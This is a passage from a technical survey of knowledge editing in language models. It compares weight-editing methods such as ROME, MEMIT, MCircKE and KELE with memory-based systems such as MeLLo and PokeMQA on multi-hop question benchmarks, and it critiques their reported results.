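### MCircKE: adapting only the traced components

Zhao and colleagues edit at a finer scale than whole layers. Their method, MCircKE, first looks for the attention heads, MLPs and connections that a model uses for a multi-hop question, and then fine-tunes only those.

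The search compares two prompts. In the paper's example, the first asks for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen, and the second asks the same about Lionel Messi. For each connection $e$ between two components, MCircKE estimates how much it contributes to the difference in the model's answers:

$$\text{score}(e) \approx \Delta_e \cdot \frac{g_e(0.2) + g_e(0.4) + g_e(0.6) + g_e(0.8) + g_e(1)}{5}$$

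Here $\Delta_e$ is the difference between the connection's signals for the two prompts, and $g_e(t)$ is the gradient of the outcome with respect to that signal when the input is a fraction $t$ of the way from the second prompt to the first. MCircKE keeps the highest-scoring connections (5,000 in GPT-J) and trains LoRA matrices only in the components they join, using just the edited fact as training text.

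In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, Zhao and colleagues found that some attention heads mainly helped recover the bridge entity and others mainly helped recover the final answer. The median layer was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second, which agrees with the order that Biran and colleagues found. However, 31 of the 54 heads with a measurable effect contributed to both steps.

The next table gives the results on MQuAKE's corrected subset.

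| Method | GPT-J: multi-hop | GPT-J: single fact | Qwen2.5 7B: multi-hop | Qwen2.5 7B: single fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.8% | 47.6% | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| ROME | 23.2% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 85.8% |
| CaKE | 56.3% | 85.3% | 35.4% | 84.5% |
| MCircKE | 59.3% | 85.2% | 46.2% | 87.9% |

MCircKE came first on both models, but its lead over CaKE on GPT-J was only 3 points. On Qwen2.5, ROME did better than CaKE. In CaKE's own paper, ROME scored 8.8 percent and CaKE 63.1 percent on the same dataset with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. Such a large reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any one paper's ranking of methods.

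Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the traced components matter. On 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, adapting them gave 67.7 percent multi-hop accuracy, compared with 39.3 percent for updating the whole model, 26.0 percent for updating only the MLPs and 15.1 percent for an equally large random set of connections. The comparison with the random set is less informative because that version recalled only 26 percent of the edited facts. The MLP-only version recalled 59 percent, so its low multi-hop score is better evidence that changing the MLPs alone is not enough for multi-hop questions.

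The main reservation about MCircKE is that it uses information about the test question before making the edit. It traces its components from a prompt that joins the single-hop statements supplied with the test instance. The prompt uses the original facts, so it does not reveal the new answer, but it does reveal which relations will follow one another. A developer who updates a model's record of who is Prime Minister does not know whether users will ask about the Prime Minister's spouse, birthplace or university.

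The ablation does not include tracing from the edited fact alone, which would show how much this information helps. The components traced for 200 different questions overlapped much more than random sets would, so a developer might be able to reuse one set for many edits. Zhao and colleagues leave this to future work and have tested only one edit at a time.

### Longer chains and lists

The evidence that a model completes one hop after another is strongest for two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Biran and colleagues' technique to MQuAKE questions of up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. With two hops, the order was as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last token at layer 10.1. With four hops, the order reversed,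 and the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them. If so, placing an edited fact at the right depth may not be enough for a long chain of hops, because the model can recall the old answer without using the edited fact.

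Such direct recall does not always stop an edit from changing the answer, at least for two-hop questions. *CaKE* uses questions that Llama 3 8B Instruct could answer even with the first relation left out, which suggests a remembered association. After the first hop was edited with AlphaEdit, the model still switched to the new answer in about 65 percent of cases.

All of these experiments use one-to-one chains, so they do not show what happens when the bridge is a list, as in a question about the professions of Prince's siblings. The later layers would then need every sibling, including the newly added one, whereas LEGIBLE's target is the vector of one entity and IFMET's second edit promotes one object. Yan and Jia found that a model retrieves all the items of a list at each step, which suggests that several entities can be available at once. But they studied lists that a model writes out,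 and here the model would have to use the list internally to reach another answer.

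## New answers that intrude and old answers that survive

When an edited model fails a compound question, it often gives one of two wrong answers. When asked who is married to the British Prime Minister, it may answer "Rishi Sunak", the newly inserted object, or "Carrie Johnson", the answer from before the edit. The same edit can cause both errors, and reducing one can make the other worse.

### The inserted object in the wrong place

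Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called EVOKE to measure how often the inserted object intrudes. One of its edits changes the home city of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. EVOKE then asks four kinds of question to which "Philadelphia" is the wrong answer:

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
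|---|---|---|
| Same subject, another relation | What is Spike Hughes's profession? | Musician |
| Another subject, same relation | Where does Max Mosley come from? | London |
| Multi-hop | What famous food is associated with Hughes's home city? | Cheesesteaks |
| Prefix distraction | The new fact about Hughes, then the question about Mosley | London |

EVOKE's name for the first test is "subject specificity", while RippleEdits calls nearly the same test "relation specificity".

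A model overfits on a question if it gives the inserted object a higher probability than the correct answer. Ye and colleagues measured how often this happened in three recent chat models, before and after a MEMIT edit:

| Model | Same subject, another relation: before | After | Another subject, same relation: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 72.9% | 10.4% | 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 70.3% | 16.2% | 21.2% |
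| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 18.6% |

The "before" columns show that the unedited models already preferred the wrong object in 10 to 16 percent of questions about other subjects. Editing raised that rate by only 5 to 8 points, compared with about 70 points for questions about the edited subject. This is subject overfitting, in which the model tends to give the new object whenever the edited subject appears.

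The difference comes from the subject key. This key is nearly the same in questions about Hughes's profession and his home city, so both trigger nearly the whole change. The key for Max Mosley is different and triggers little of it.

Fine-tuning and MEND, which do not write to a subject key, overfit more often than ROME on questions about other subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning led to overfitting in 88 percent of questions about the same subject and 92 percent of those about other subjects. The rates were 26 and 60 percent for MEND, and 57 and 16 percent for ROME. Fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all overfit, but only ROME and MEMIT tie the new object mainly to the subject. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists the focus on subjects among the open problems of model editing.

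These rates only compare two answers, and a model might write a third. But the inserted object can also become likely in absolute terms. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that ROME edits to GPT-J raised the object's average probability on questions about the same subject from 0.6 to 54 percent, while the correct answer's probability fell from 7.0 to 1.8 percent.

### Answers that the inserted object blocks

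He and colleagues tested whether the inserted object can hide a correct answer that the model has otherwise found. They used ROME to edit the first fact of two-hop questions in GPT-J. They then removed the first-hop answer from the model's output and checked whether the correct answer came next. In the running example, this would mean removing "Rishi Sunak" and seeing whether "Akshata Murty" takes its place. If $C_{org}$ is the set of questions the model gets right normally and $C_{abl}$ the set it gets right after the removal, the blocked share is

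$$\frac{|C_{abl}| - |C_{org}|}{|C_{abl}|}$$

| Layers edited | Right normally | Right after removal | Blocked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 85 | 121 | 29.8% |
| 20 | 28 | 30 | 6.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23 | 52 | 55.8% |

After a single edit at layer 5, removing the first-hop answer raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121, as many as the unedited model gave. Blocking could therefore explain the whole drop in this test.

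With six copies of the edit, the number of blocked answers fell from 36 to 29, but the blocked share nearly doubled because the model found far fewer correct answers overall. Even with the first-hop answer removed, it got only 52 questions right, so most of the damage from six copies has some other cause.

The exact counts may be unreliable because they do not match other results in the paper. For six copies, 23 correct answers out of 240 questions would be about 10 percent, but He and colleagues report 23.3 percent accuracy for the same kind of edit.

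### Making the new fact less dominant

Zhang, Ye and colleagues proposed a repair called Learn the Inference (LTI). It adds constraints at three stages of recall so that the edited model handles a new fact much as an unedited model does when it is given that fact in its prompt. Developers can combine LTI with ROME or MEMIT, and the version with MEMIT is called MEMIT-LTI.

The next table gives the average probabilities of three possible answers to EVOKE's multi-hop questions in GPT-J:

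| Method | Inserted object | Old answer | Correct new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| ROME | 41.0% | 3.7% | 18.0% |
| ROME with LTI | 11.1% | 6.4% | 17.2% |
| MEMIT | 25.8% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| MEMIT-LTI | 16.4% | 7.2% | 17.0% |

Even without LTI, both methods more than tripled the probability of the correct new answer. The edits therefore affected the dependent answer, but they raised the probability of the inserted object even more.

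LTI reduced the intrusion by making the inserted object less likely, without making the correct answer more likely. With ROME, the share of questions on which the correct answer was more likely than the inserted object rose from 35 to 70 percent. The old answer recovered some of its probability, and the share on which the correct answer was more likely than the old one fell from 81 to 77 percent with ROME and from 76 to 70 percent with MEMIT.

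Ye and colleagues found a simpler repair that reduced intrusion more than MEMIT-LTI did. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value in steps, and the learning rate controls how far each step moves the trial vector. Both methods use a rate of 0.5, and most later methods of this type copied that setting. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces vectors far longer than those the model normally computes for a subject. MEMIT then shortens any vector that exceeds a limit, but the result is still outside the normal range.

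They lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. The resulting vectors fell within the normal range. On Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT with these settings did better than MEMIT-LTI at recalling the edit and on all four of EVOKE's overfitting tests.

If each step moves a coordinate by at most the learning rate, as is roughly true of the Adam optimiser, 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 can move it by up to 12.5, while 100 steps at 0.01 can move it by at most 1. The original search can therefore end much further from the model's usual vectors, even though both searches produce the new object.

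The comparison covers one model, and it changes the number of steps along with the learning rate. The overfitting tests also don't measure whether the old answer becomes more likely, as it did with LTI. That seems a real possibility, because a weaker edit is less able to override what the model learned in training.

### How much of the old fact remains

When an edited model was tested on the edited fact itself, He and colleagues found the old object still among its ten most likely tokens in 46 percent of cases. This suggests that the old fact survives, but some old objects might rank that high because they are plausible answers of the right type, such as well-known cities.

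*One Mask to Rule Them All* provides stronger evidence that old answers survive editing. It trains a mask that sets some of the weights in an edited matrix to zero, at the same positions for every edit. The mask was trained on edits to 3,000 facts and then applied to edits it had not been trained on. The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of a layer's weights, depending on the model and method. With the mask, the model again preferred the old object in 68 to 82 percent of the new cases, compared with at most 7.2 percent before masking.

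Setting weights to zero cannot write thousands of different facts into a model, so the old facts must still have been in it. The paper concludes that edits suppress old facts by making attention in later layers focus too heavily on the new signal. It argues that this is why edits fail to spread to related facts, but the reversal tests cover only the edited facts.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, studied whether this remaining knowledge affects multi-hop questions. Their retain score measures how strongly the edited model still supports the old object $o$ when asked about the edited fact:

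$$RS = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $D_o$ is the model's raw score for the old object, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for all tokens. A retain score of 10 means the old object's raw score is ten standard deviations above the mean.

The researchers edited GPT-J with ROME and grouped MQuAKE's questions by retain score. When the score was higher, the model gave the old multi-hop answer more often and the correct one less often. However, they summed the scores of all the edits in a chain, so chains with more edits tend to have higher totals. Some of the pattern could therefore reflect the number of edits instead of how much of each old fact remains.

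### Erasing the old object

A more direct test is to weaken the old fact and see whether multi-hop answers improve. KELE does this by adding a term to ROME's search for the new value:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \max\big(0,\ D_o - D_{[k]}\big)$$

$D_{[k]}$ is the $k$-th highest score among all tokens. If $k$ is 3, the term penalises the old object until its score is no higher than the third highest. A larger $k$ pushes the old object further down the ranking.

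The table gives results on 3,000 MQuAKE instances, averaged over three ways of prompting, one of which asks for written reasoning. KELE averages over the three wordings of each question, which is stricter than MQuAKE's usual rule that one correct answer is enough.

| Model | Method | Correct answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| | KELE | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 14.0% | 37.3% |
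| | MEMIT | 17.1% | 33.8% |
| | KELE | 19.0% | 27.4% |

Compared with ROME, KELE reduced old answers in GPT-J by 5.1 points and raised correct answers by 1.8. In Llama 2, old answers fell by 9.8 points and correct ones rose by 5.0. Erasure therefore helps, but correct answers rose by much less than old answers fell. The paper does not report how many of the remaining answers named the inserted object.

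Increasing $k$ to strengthen the erasure made the models give fewer old answers, but after a point the share of correct answers stopped rising or fell. Zhang, Fang and colleagues suggest that strong erasure disrupts other parts of the model's reasoning. They also warn that suppressing an object for one subject could weaken it for others, though KELE's scores on CounterFact's neighbour test were almost the same as ROME's.

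The old answer is a bigger problem in the KELE experiments than on EVOKE, where GPT-J edited with ROME assigned it an average probability of only 3.7 percent. The benchmarks' designs may explain the difference. EVOKE's multi-hop questions name the edited subject, so the model computes the subject key and receives the new value. In many MQuAKE questions, the edited subject is an unnamed bridge entity, so the edit may be in too early a layer to help.

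One of KELE's examples fits this explanation. An edit changes the film director Satyajit Ray's child from Sandip Ray to Kisshomaru Ueshiba. The question asks for the citizenship of the child of the person who created the fictional detective Feluda, without naming Ray. The model edited with ROME gave the old answer, "India", while the one edited with KELE correctly answered "Japan". But the explanation is incomplete, because in another example, after an edit to the founder of the company Junkers, the ROME model gave the old answer even though the question named Junkers.

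### Reaching the old fact through its neighbours

Even if an edit removed every trace of the old triple, a model might still infer it from other facts. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, tested this with chains of separate questions. In one case, they used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edit passed the direct test, but the model could still place Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, which together imply the old answer. Of 100 chains that led to Hogwarts before the edit, 80 still did so afterwards.

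Their measure, indirect fact recovery (IFR), estimates how much of each chain survives. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the original model gives the expected answer to question $j$ of chain $i$, and $p'_{ij}$ the probability that the edited model still gives that answer. For a chain of $n_i$ questions,

$$R_i = \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} p_{ij}, \qquad R'_i = \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} p'_{ij}, \qquad IFR = \frac{\sum_i (R'_i / R_i)/\sqrt{n_i}}{\sum_i 1/\sqrt{n_i}}$$

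The square root gives shorter chains more weight. An IFR of 0 means no chain still leads to the old fact, and 1 means the chains work as well as before the edit. The Harry Potter edit had a reported IFR of 0.78, though the paper's separate figures for each chain length give about 0.63 if all 100 chains count.

The full benchmark, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains of one to five questions. The table shows results for three of the five editing methods tested on Llama 3 8B. Preservation measures how well the model retains surrounding facts about subjects other than the edited one, such as Gryffindor's link to Hogwarts.

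| Method | Direct edit success | IFR (lower is better) | Preservation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.8% | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 79.2% | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| ROME | 83.3% | 0.134 | 0.685 |

Much of ROME's low IFR may come from general damage to the model rather than successful editing. Because IFR multiplies the strengths of the links in a chain, an edit that weakened every link to 68.5 percent of its original strength would leave a five-question chain at about 15 percent. A method could therefore lower its IFR just by making the model forget the surrounding facts.

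A high IFR does not prove that the old triple survives either. Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, and the edit gives no reason to change that. A model could stay consistent by changing Harry's house instead, but the edit request doesn't include that change. The question chains thus test whether the model's facts still fit together, while the mask and the retain score are used to detect traces of the edited fact.

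On chains with only one question, which ask about the edited fact directly, AlphaEdit's IFR was 0.413 in Llama 3, despite its 95.8 percent success on the direct edit test. That test requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one, whereas IFR is based on whether the old object appears in the text the model writes. The old object can therefore still appear fairly often after an apparently successful edit.

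### What the two faults do to compound questions

The next table shows how both faults would affect three kinds of question. The entries are inferred from the mechanisms above, not from experiments. In the last two rows, an edit changes Microsoft's managers from John, Smith and Dave to Smith, Eden and Keyes. The last row also assumes that John and Eden sit on a charity's board.

| Question | Correct answer | If the new answer intrudes | If the old answer survives |
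|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain:** Who is married to the Prime Minister? | Akshata Murty | Rishi Sunak | Carrie Johnson |
| **List:** Who manages Microsoft? | Smith, Eden, Keyes | No visible error | John or Dave also appears |
| **Intersection:** Which Microsoft managers sit on the board? | Eden | Smith, Eden, Keyes | John, Eden |

The chain in the table has an edited first hop. If the edit changed the last hop instead, intrusion would produce the correct answer.

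Intrusion can't be detected when the question asks for the edited list, because the inserted objects belong there. It would show up in a question about another list with the same subject, for example if the model named Smith, Eden and Keyes as Microsoft's founders. In an intersection question, it causes the same kind of error as in the question about Ted Schroeder's schools.

Erasing old answers is risky when an edit only adds to a list. If an edit gives Prince a brother and a term like KELE's treats Tyka Nelson as the old object, it would make the model less likely to give a correct answer. A method that erases old answers therefore needs a set edit, which specifies which objects to delete and which to keep.

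An intersection can also hide old answers that survive. Dave is not on the board, so a model that still counted him as a manager could answer correctly. Still counting John as a manager would cause an error, because he is on the board. A union question about everyone who manages Microsoft or sits on the board would reveal the mistake about Dave but not the one about John, who belongs in the answer as a board member.

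## Keeping edits in text instead of in the weights

When an edited model fails a compound question, either the edit stored the new fact badly or the model can't reason with it. One way to tell which is to give the unedited model the new fact as text. If it then answers correctly, it already had the reasoning ability and the other facts it needed.

In-context editing beat ROME on RippleEdits, and the result is similar for multi-hop questions. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on MQuAKE, editing one instance at a time. MEMIT scored 15.0 percent, while the unedited model scored 44.1 percent when PokeMQA, their own memory-based method, supplied the edits as text. Hop-wise accuracy was 6.4 percent with MEMIT and 30.6 percent with PokeMQA. PokeMQA also gives the model a hint about the question's main entity, but this explains little of the gap, because hop-wise accuracy was still 29.3 percent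 without it.

### MeLLo's loop

Most of these systems build on MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues released together with MQuAKE. MeLLo stores each edit as a sentence, such as "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada". A retriever, which is a separate small model, turns sentences and questions into vectors and finds the stored sentence closest to a given question. Four worked examples in the prompt teach the main model to repeat these steps:

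1. Write the next sub-question.
2. Draft an answer from its own knowledge.
3. Read the stored edit that the retriever finds closest to the sub-question.
4. Replace the draft if the edit contradicts it, and otherwise keep it.
5. Go on to the next sub-question or give the final answer.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question about the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen:

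| Sub-question | Draft answer | Closest stored edit | Conflict? | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | No | Jared Kushner |
| What is Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Yes | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | No | Ottawa |

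The retriever always returns an edit, so the model has to recognise that two of these three are irrelevant. If it missed the conflict in the second row, its next subquestion would be about the capital of the United States, and it would answer "Seattle", which would come from a stored edit but still be wrong.

With GPT-J and the edits for one instance in the store, MeLLo answered 38.9 percent of the questions, compared with 11.8 percent for MEMIT with step-by-step prompting. With the edits for all 3,000 instances, the scores were 14.2 and 5.4 percent. MeLLo did better with GPT-3.5, but its accuracy still fell as the store grew:

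| Instances whose edits are in the store | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever found every edit needed | 88.1% | 68.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Correct answer | 52.1% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

The model often answers incorrectly even when it retrieves all the relevant edits. With the smallest store, retrieval was complete for 88.1 percent of instances, and the model answered 52.1 percent of all instances correctly. Even if every correct answer came from an instance with complete retrieval, the model answered at most 59 percent of those instances correctly. With the largest store, the maximum is 52 percent. Zhong and colleagues put this share at 73.1 percent, which is too high to be consistent with their own table. The figure may date from before they corrected the dataset.

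### What PokeMQA changes

MeLLo uses a single prompt to make one model plan, answer and judge conflicts. Gu and colleagues argue that this is too much at once, so PokeMQA uses a separate scope detector to check each sub-question against the stored edits before the main model answers it. The main model then never has to compare an edit with its own draft answer. In the detector, one small trained model discards most of the edits, and a second compares the rest with the sub-question more closely. If an edit applies, the system adds it to the prompt and the main model answers from it. Otherwise, the main model answers from its own knowledge.

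PokeMQA adds a hint about the question's main entity, which helps with the first sub-question. For a question about Messi, it looks up the name in Wikidata and adds that Messi is a human.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and all the edits from MQuAKE-CF-3k in the store, PokeMQA scored 45.9 percent and MeLLo 35.3 percent. Their hop-wise accuracy was 39.8 and 25.3 percent, respectively. PokeMQA's detector had some advantage because Gu and colleagues trained it on other MQuAKE-CF instances, whose edits changed the same kinds of relation.

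### Plans that leave out a step

An edit in the store has no effect if the model's plan never reaches it. Cheng and colleagues found that plans for CompKE questions left out the intersection step when none of the examples in the prompt included one. For the question about *Christine* and *Pacific Heights*, such a plan might look up both lists of filming locations but never compare them. A better retriever would not help, because both lists could already be correct.

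Plans for ordinary chains can also be too short. Simon and Ewetz (2025), in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, counted the relations in their system's plans and found that plans for questions with more hops were more often missing a relation. They think the prompt was probably the cause, since two of its four examples had only two hops.

Their system, CHECK, looks for errors in a plan before carrying it out, much as a compiler checks a program before running it. Each relation takes a person, place or thing as input and produces one of these as output. CHECK counts the points at which neighbouring relations do not fit together:

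$$\mathcal{A} = \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[T_i^{out} \neq T_{i+1}^{in}\big]$$

Here $T_i^{out}$ is the type relation $i$ produces and $T_{i+1}^{in}$ is the type the next relation needs. Suppose the plan for the *WALL-E* question lists relations in the order creator, headquarters, employer. "Creator" produces a person, but "headquarters" needs a thing. "Headquarters" produces a place, but "employer" needs a person. These two mismatches give a penalty of 2, and swapping the last two relations reduces it to 0. If no order fits, CHECK prompts the model for a new plan, with more randomness in its output each time.

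This check catches relations in the wrong order better than missing ones. In the Ivanka Trump question, "spouse" takes a person and produces a person, so a plan that left it out would still have matching types, and the system would look up Ivanka Trump's own citizenship. The check also cannot restore a missing intersection, because it treats every plan as a single chain.

### Edits that the loop skips

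A plan that includes every step can also miss an edit because of how a sub-question is worded. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "edit skipping". In one of its examples, the store lists Donald Trump as US president and the question asks where the First Lady was born. If the first sub-question is "Who is the First Lady of the United States?", the model can answer it from memory in one step. The stored edit may not seem to contradict that answer, because it concerns the president. Similarly, a store that lists Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister might not stop a model from naming Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife.

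The opposite mismatch occurs when a sub-question is too detailed. In one example, an edit places Los Angeles in Asia. PokeMQA generated a sub-question about which state Los Angeles is in, found no edit about states, and reached the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues' method, IRAKE, searches the stored edits before planning. It retrieves the three closest to the whole question, and the model picks the most useful one. IRAKE gives the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Who is the president of the USA?", to guide its next sub-question. It withholds the new answer at this stage because a fact that contradicts the model's knowledge might disturb its planning. IRAKE also gives the model an example of how it solved a similar question, from a library of 500 training cases.

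IRAKE scored 55.2 percent on MQuAKE-2002 with Llama 3 8B Instruct and all the edits in the store, and 42.1 percent without guidance from the retrieved edits. IRAKE took 14.6 seconds per instance, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA.

IRAKE also backtracks if the model reaches a final answer and its latest guided steps used no stored edit. The system returns to an earlier point and tries again without guidance. This suits MQuAKE's edited instances, which all depend on at least one edit. Most questions from real users would not depend on any, and these scores do not measure how often searching for a relevant edit would cause errors on such questions.

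### Early errors and weak judges

An early mistake in the loop can spoil every later step. If each step were independently right 90 percent of the time, a four-step chain would succeed only 66 percent of the time.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a question about the home country of the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model drafts "Mozart", and the retriever returns an edit about the author of *The Little Prince*. The model wrongly sees a conflict, switches to Saint-Exupéry and answers "France". (The example is an unlucky one, since Beaumarchais, who wrote the original play, was French.)

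Tree of Editing follows several lines of reasoning at once. At each point it generates three sub-questions, scores them for relevance and usefulness, and continues with the best two at each level. It returns the answer whose path has the highest average score. A separate small model, the observer, compares each draft with the closest edit. The system keeps the draft only if the observer assigns the highest probability to the two being unrelated.

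The tests on MQuAKE-CF with Llama 3 8B Instruct show how much each part contributes:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MeLLo | 30.4% |
| Tree of Editing with a single path | 42.0% |
| Full tree, with Llama 3 8B as the judge of conflicts | 38.1% |
| Full tree, with the observer | 53.1% |

A single path with a good conflict judge did better than a full tree with a weak one. Llama 3 8B judged conflicts correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent for the observer. Guo and colleagues attribute such errors to a model's bias towards its own answers. MeLLo also did better with a better main model, scoring 45.3 percent with GPT-4o.

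### Small models and outside knowledge

Small models may struggle to follow the loop. Cheng and colleagues gave this explanation for MeLLo's low scores on a model with three billion parameters. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, reports that MeLLo scored 1.9 percent with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on MQuAKE's corrected subset, and the same explanation may apply there. MEMIT scored 6.8 percent on the same model and data, so storing edits as text is not always better than editing the weights.

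EchoEdit trains a small planner to split questions the way GPT-4o does. It builds a graph of facts around each edit, using triples from an outside knowledge graph and facts the model recalls. A language model then writes rules for updating or removing facts in the graph. The system answers each sub-question twice, once from the graph and once with the edit as context. If the answers differ, a trained checker chooses between them.

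On the corrected subset, EchoEdit scored 68.6 percent with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ahead of its closest rival, DecKER, at 58.2 percent. Removing the planner lowered EchoEdit's score to 56.5 percent, and removing the graph lowered it to 32.8 percent. The graph's large contribution makes the result harder to interpret, because the graph may contain the facts that the test questions need, including ones the model never learned. EchoEdit's diagram labels Wikidata as the source of the outside triples, and MQuAKE's chains also come from Wikidata.

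The four newer systems share no combination of data and model, so their scores are not comparable with one another. Each row of the next table compares one of them with MeLLo and PokeMQA under the same conditions.

| New system | Data and model | MeLLo | PokeMQA | New system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRAKE | MQuAKE-2002, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 14.3% | 36.8% | 55.2% |
| CHECK | MQuAKE-2002, Vicuna 7B | 9.8% | 40.5% | 63.7% |
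| Tree of Editing | MQuAKE-CF, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 30.4% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| EchoEdit | Corrected subset (v2), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.6% | 17.1% | 68.6% |

All the models are from 2024 or earlier. Current models follow long instructions much better, so some of the problems these systems address may now be less common.

### What a correct answer shows

The systems in this table never change the model's weights, so a high score does not show that an edit has spread through the weights. In the running example, the store supplies "Rishi Sunak", the loop puts that name into the next sub-question, and the model recalls Akshata Murty from its training. The edit changes the dependent answer through text, and the system has to repeat the process for every question. Without the store, the same model would again name Boris Johnson and Carrie Johnson.

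If a model can answer a question when given the new fact as text but fails after a ROME edit, the edit probably either left the fact in a form the model couldn't use or damaged something else.

For many applications, a system that answers correctly is enough. Zhong and colleagues point out that MeLLo needs no training or access to the weights, so it also works with models that a company offers only as a service. The model keeps its other abilities, and a developer can withdraw an edit by deleting a sentence. On MQuAKE-T, which contains real changes in facts, MeLLo with GPT-3.5 scored 85.5 percent with every edit in the store. However, the store held only 96 different edits, and Gu and colleagues found that MeLLo reached many of its correct answers on this dataset through incorrect reasoning.

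The loop also makes each answer slower, and the stored edits need protection. Gu and colleagues warn that memory-based methods are "extremely vulnerable" to attackers who insert false edits.

### Lists and intersections

These systems have had little testing on questions with several correct answers. Cheng and colleagues ran MeLLo and PokeMQA on CompKE, where neither reached 50 percent. Of the four newer systems, only EchoEdit has a published result on a one-to-many test, the lenient preservation questions in RippleEdits. Shi and colleagues show this result only in a chart of what happens when they remove parts of the system. None of the four has published results on intersection questions.

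In principle, text is well suited to edits that change a set of answers, since one sentence can give Microsoft's whole new list of managers. But MeLLo and CHECK are designed for one answer per step. MeLLo retrieves only the closest edit, so if the store listed two new siblings of Prince in separate sentences, MeLLo would find only one of them for a question about his siblings. CHECK prompts the model for exactly one entity at each step, so it can't pass a list to the next step.

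## Edited models that reason in steps

Most tests of dependent facts require an edited model to answer immediately, but a chatbot can write several sentences before answering. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues edited four chat models with standard methods and asked them compound questions the way an ordinary user would. After a ROME edit, Qwen3.5 9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for reasoning correctly from the new fact, up from 6.4 before the edit. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that weight edits rarely carry over to compound questions.

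### Two ways to reach a dependent answer

Older tests check for what Ye and colleagues call direct generalization. An edit changes the answer for $(s_1, r_1)$ to $o_1^*$, and the tester expects the answer for $(s_1, r_1, r_2)$ to change with it. The prompt is often an unfinished sentence. In the running example, the edit makes "Rishi Sunak" likely after "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and the tester checks whether "Akshata Murty" has become likely after "The spouse of the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is".

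In compositional generalization, the model combines facts and skills it already has. Asked who the Prime Minister's spouse is, an edited chat model might reply that the Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak and that Sunak is married to Akshata Murty. The edit supplies only the first fact, while the second fact and the tendency to split the question in two come from training.

### Why the edit does not settle the compound answer

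Ye and colleagues base their case against direct generalization on the problem of identifiability. The argument has four steps:

1. The request consists of one sentence, and an editor succeeds if the model completes that sentence with the new object.
2. The compound question is not part of the request, so the model's answer to it has no effect on whether the edit counts as successful.
3. Two edited models can therefore both complete the sentence with "Rishi Sunak" while one names Akshata Murty as the Prime Minister's wife and the other names Carrie Johnson. The request gives no reason to prefer either model.
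4. Something else must decide which model the editor produces, such as the original weights, the choice of layers or the learning rate.

Let $p$ be the distribution of text that the edit specifies and $P_{\theta'}$ the edited model's distribution. The fit is perfect when $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, P_{\theta'}] = 0$. This divergence depends only on how the model continues prefixes that have positive probability under $p$. A compound question $z$ has $p(z) = 0$, so the model can continue it in any way without making the fit worse.

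Developers have tried three ways around this. CaKE adds compound practice questions to the training text. ROME and MEMIT restrict where and how the weights change, in the hope that the edited model is more likely to generalize. MEND trains a separate network to choose the weight change.

The argument shows that a good fit can't guarantee a correct compound answer, but it doesn't show that a correct answer is unlikely. It also applies to reworded questions, which aren't in the request either, yet ROME and MEMIT handle most of those well. LEGIBLE improved two-hop answers without training on multi-hop questions, so a well-chosen restriction can help with compound questions too.

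### How written steps change the problem

Ye and colleagues treat each relation as a function. The edit sets $\varphi_{r_1}(s_1) = o_1^*$, and the model already knows that $\varphi_{r_2}(o_1^*) = o_2^*$. Answering the compound question then means applying one function to the result of the other:

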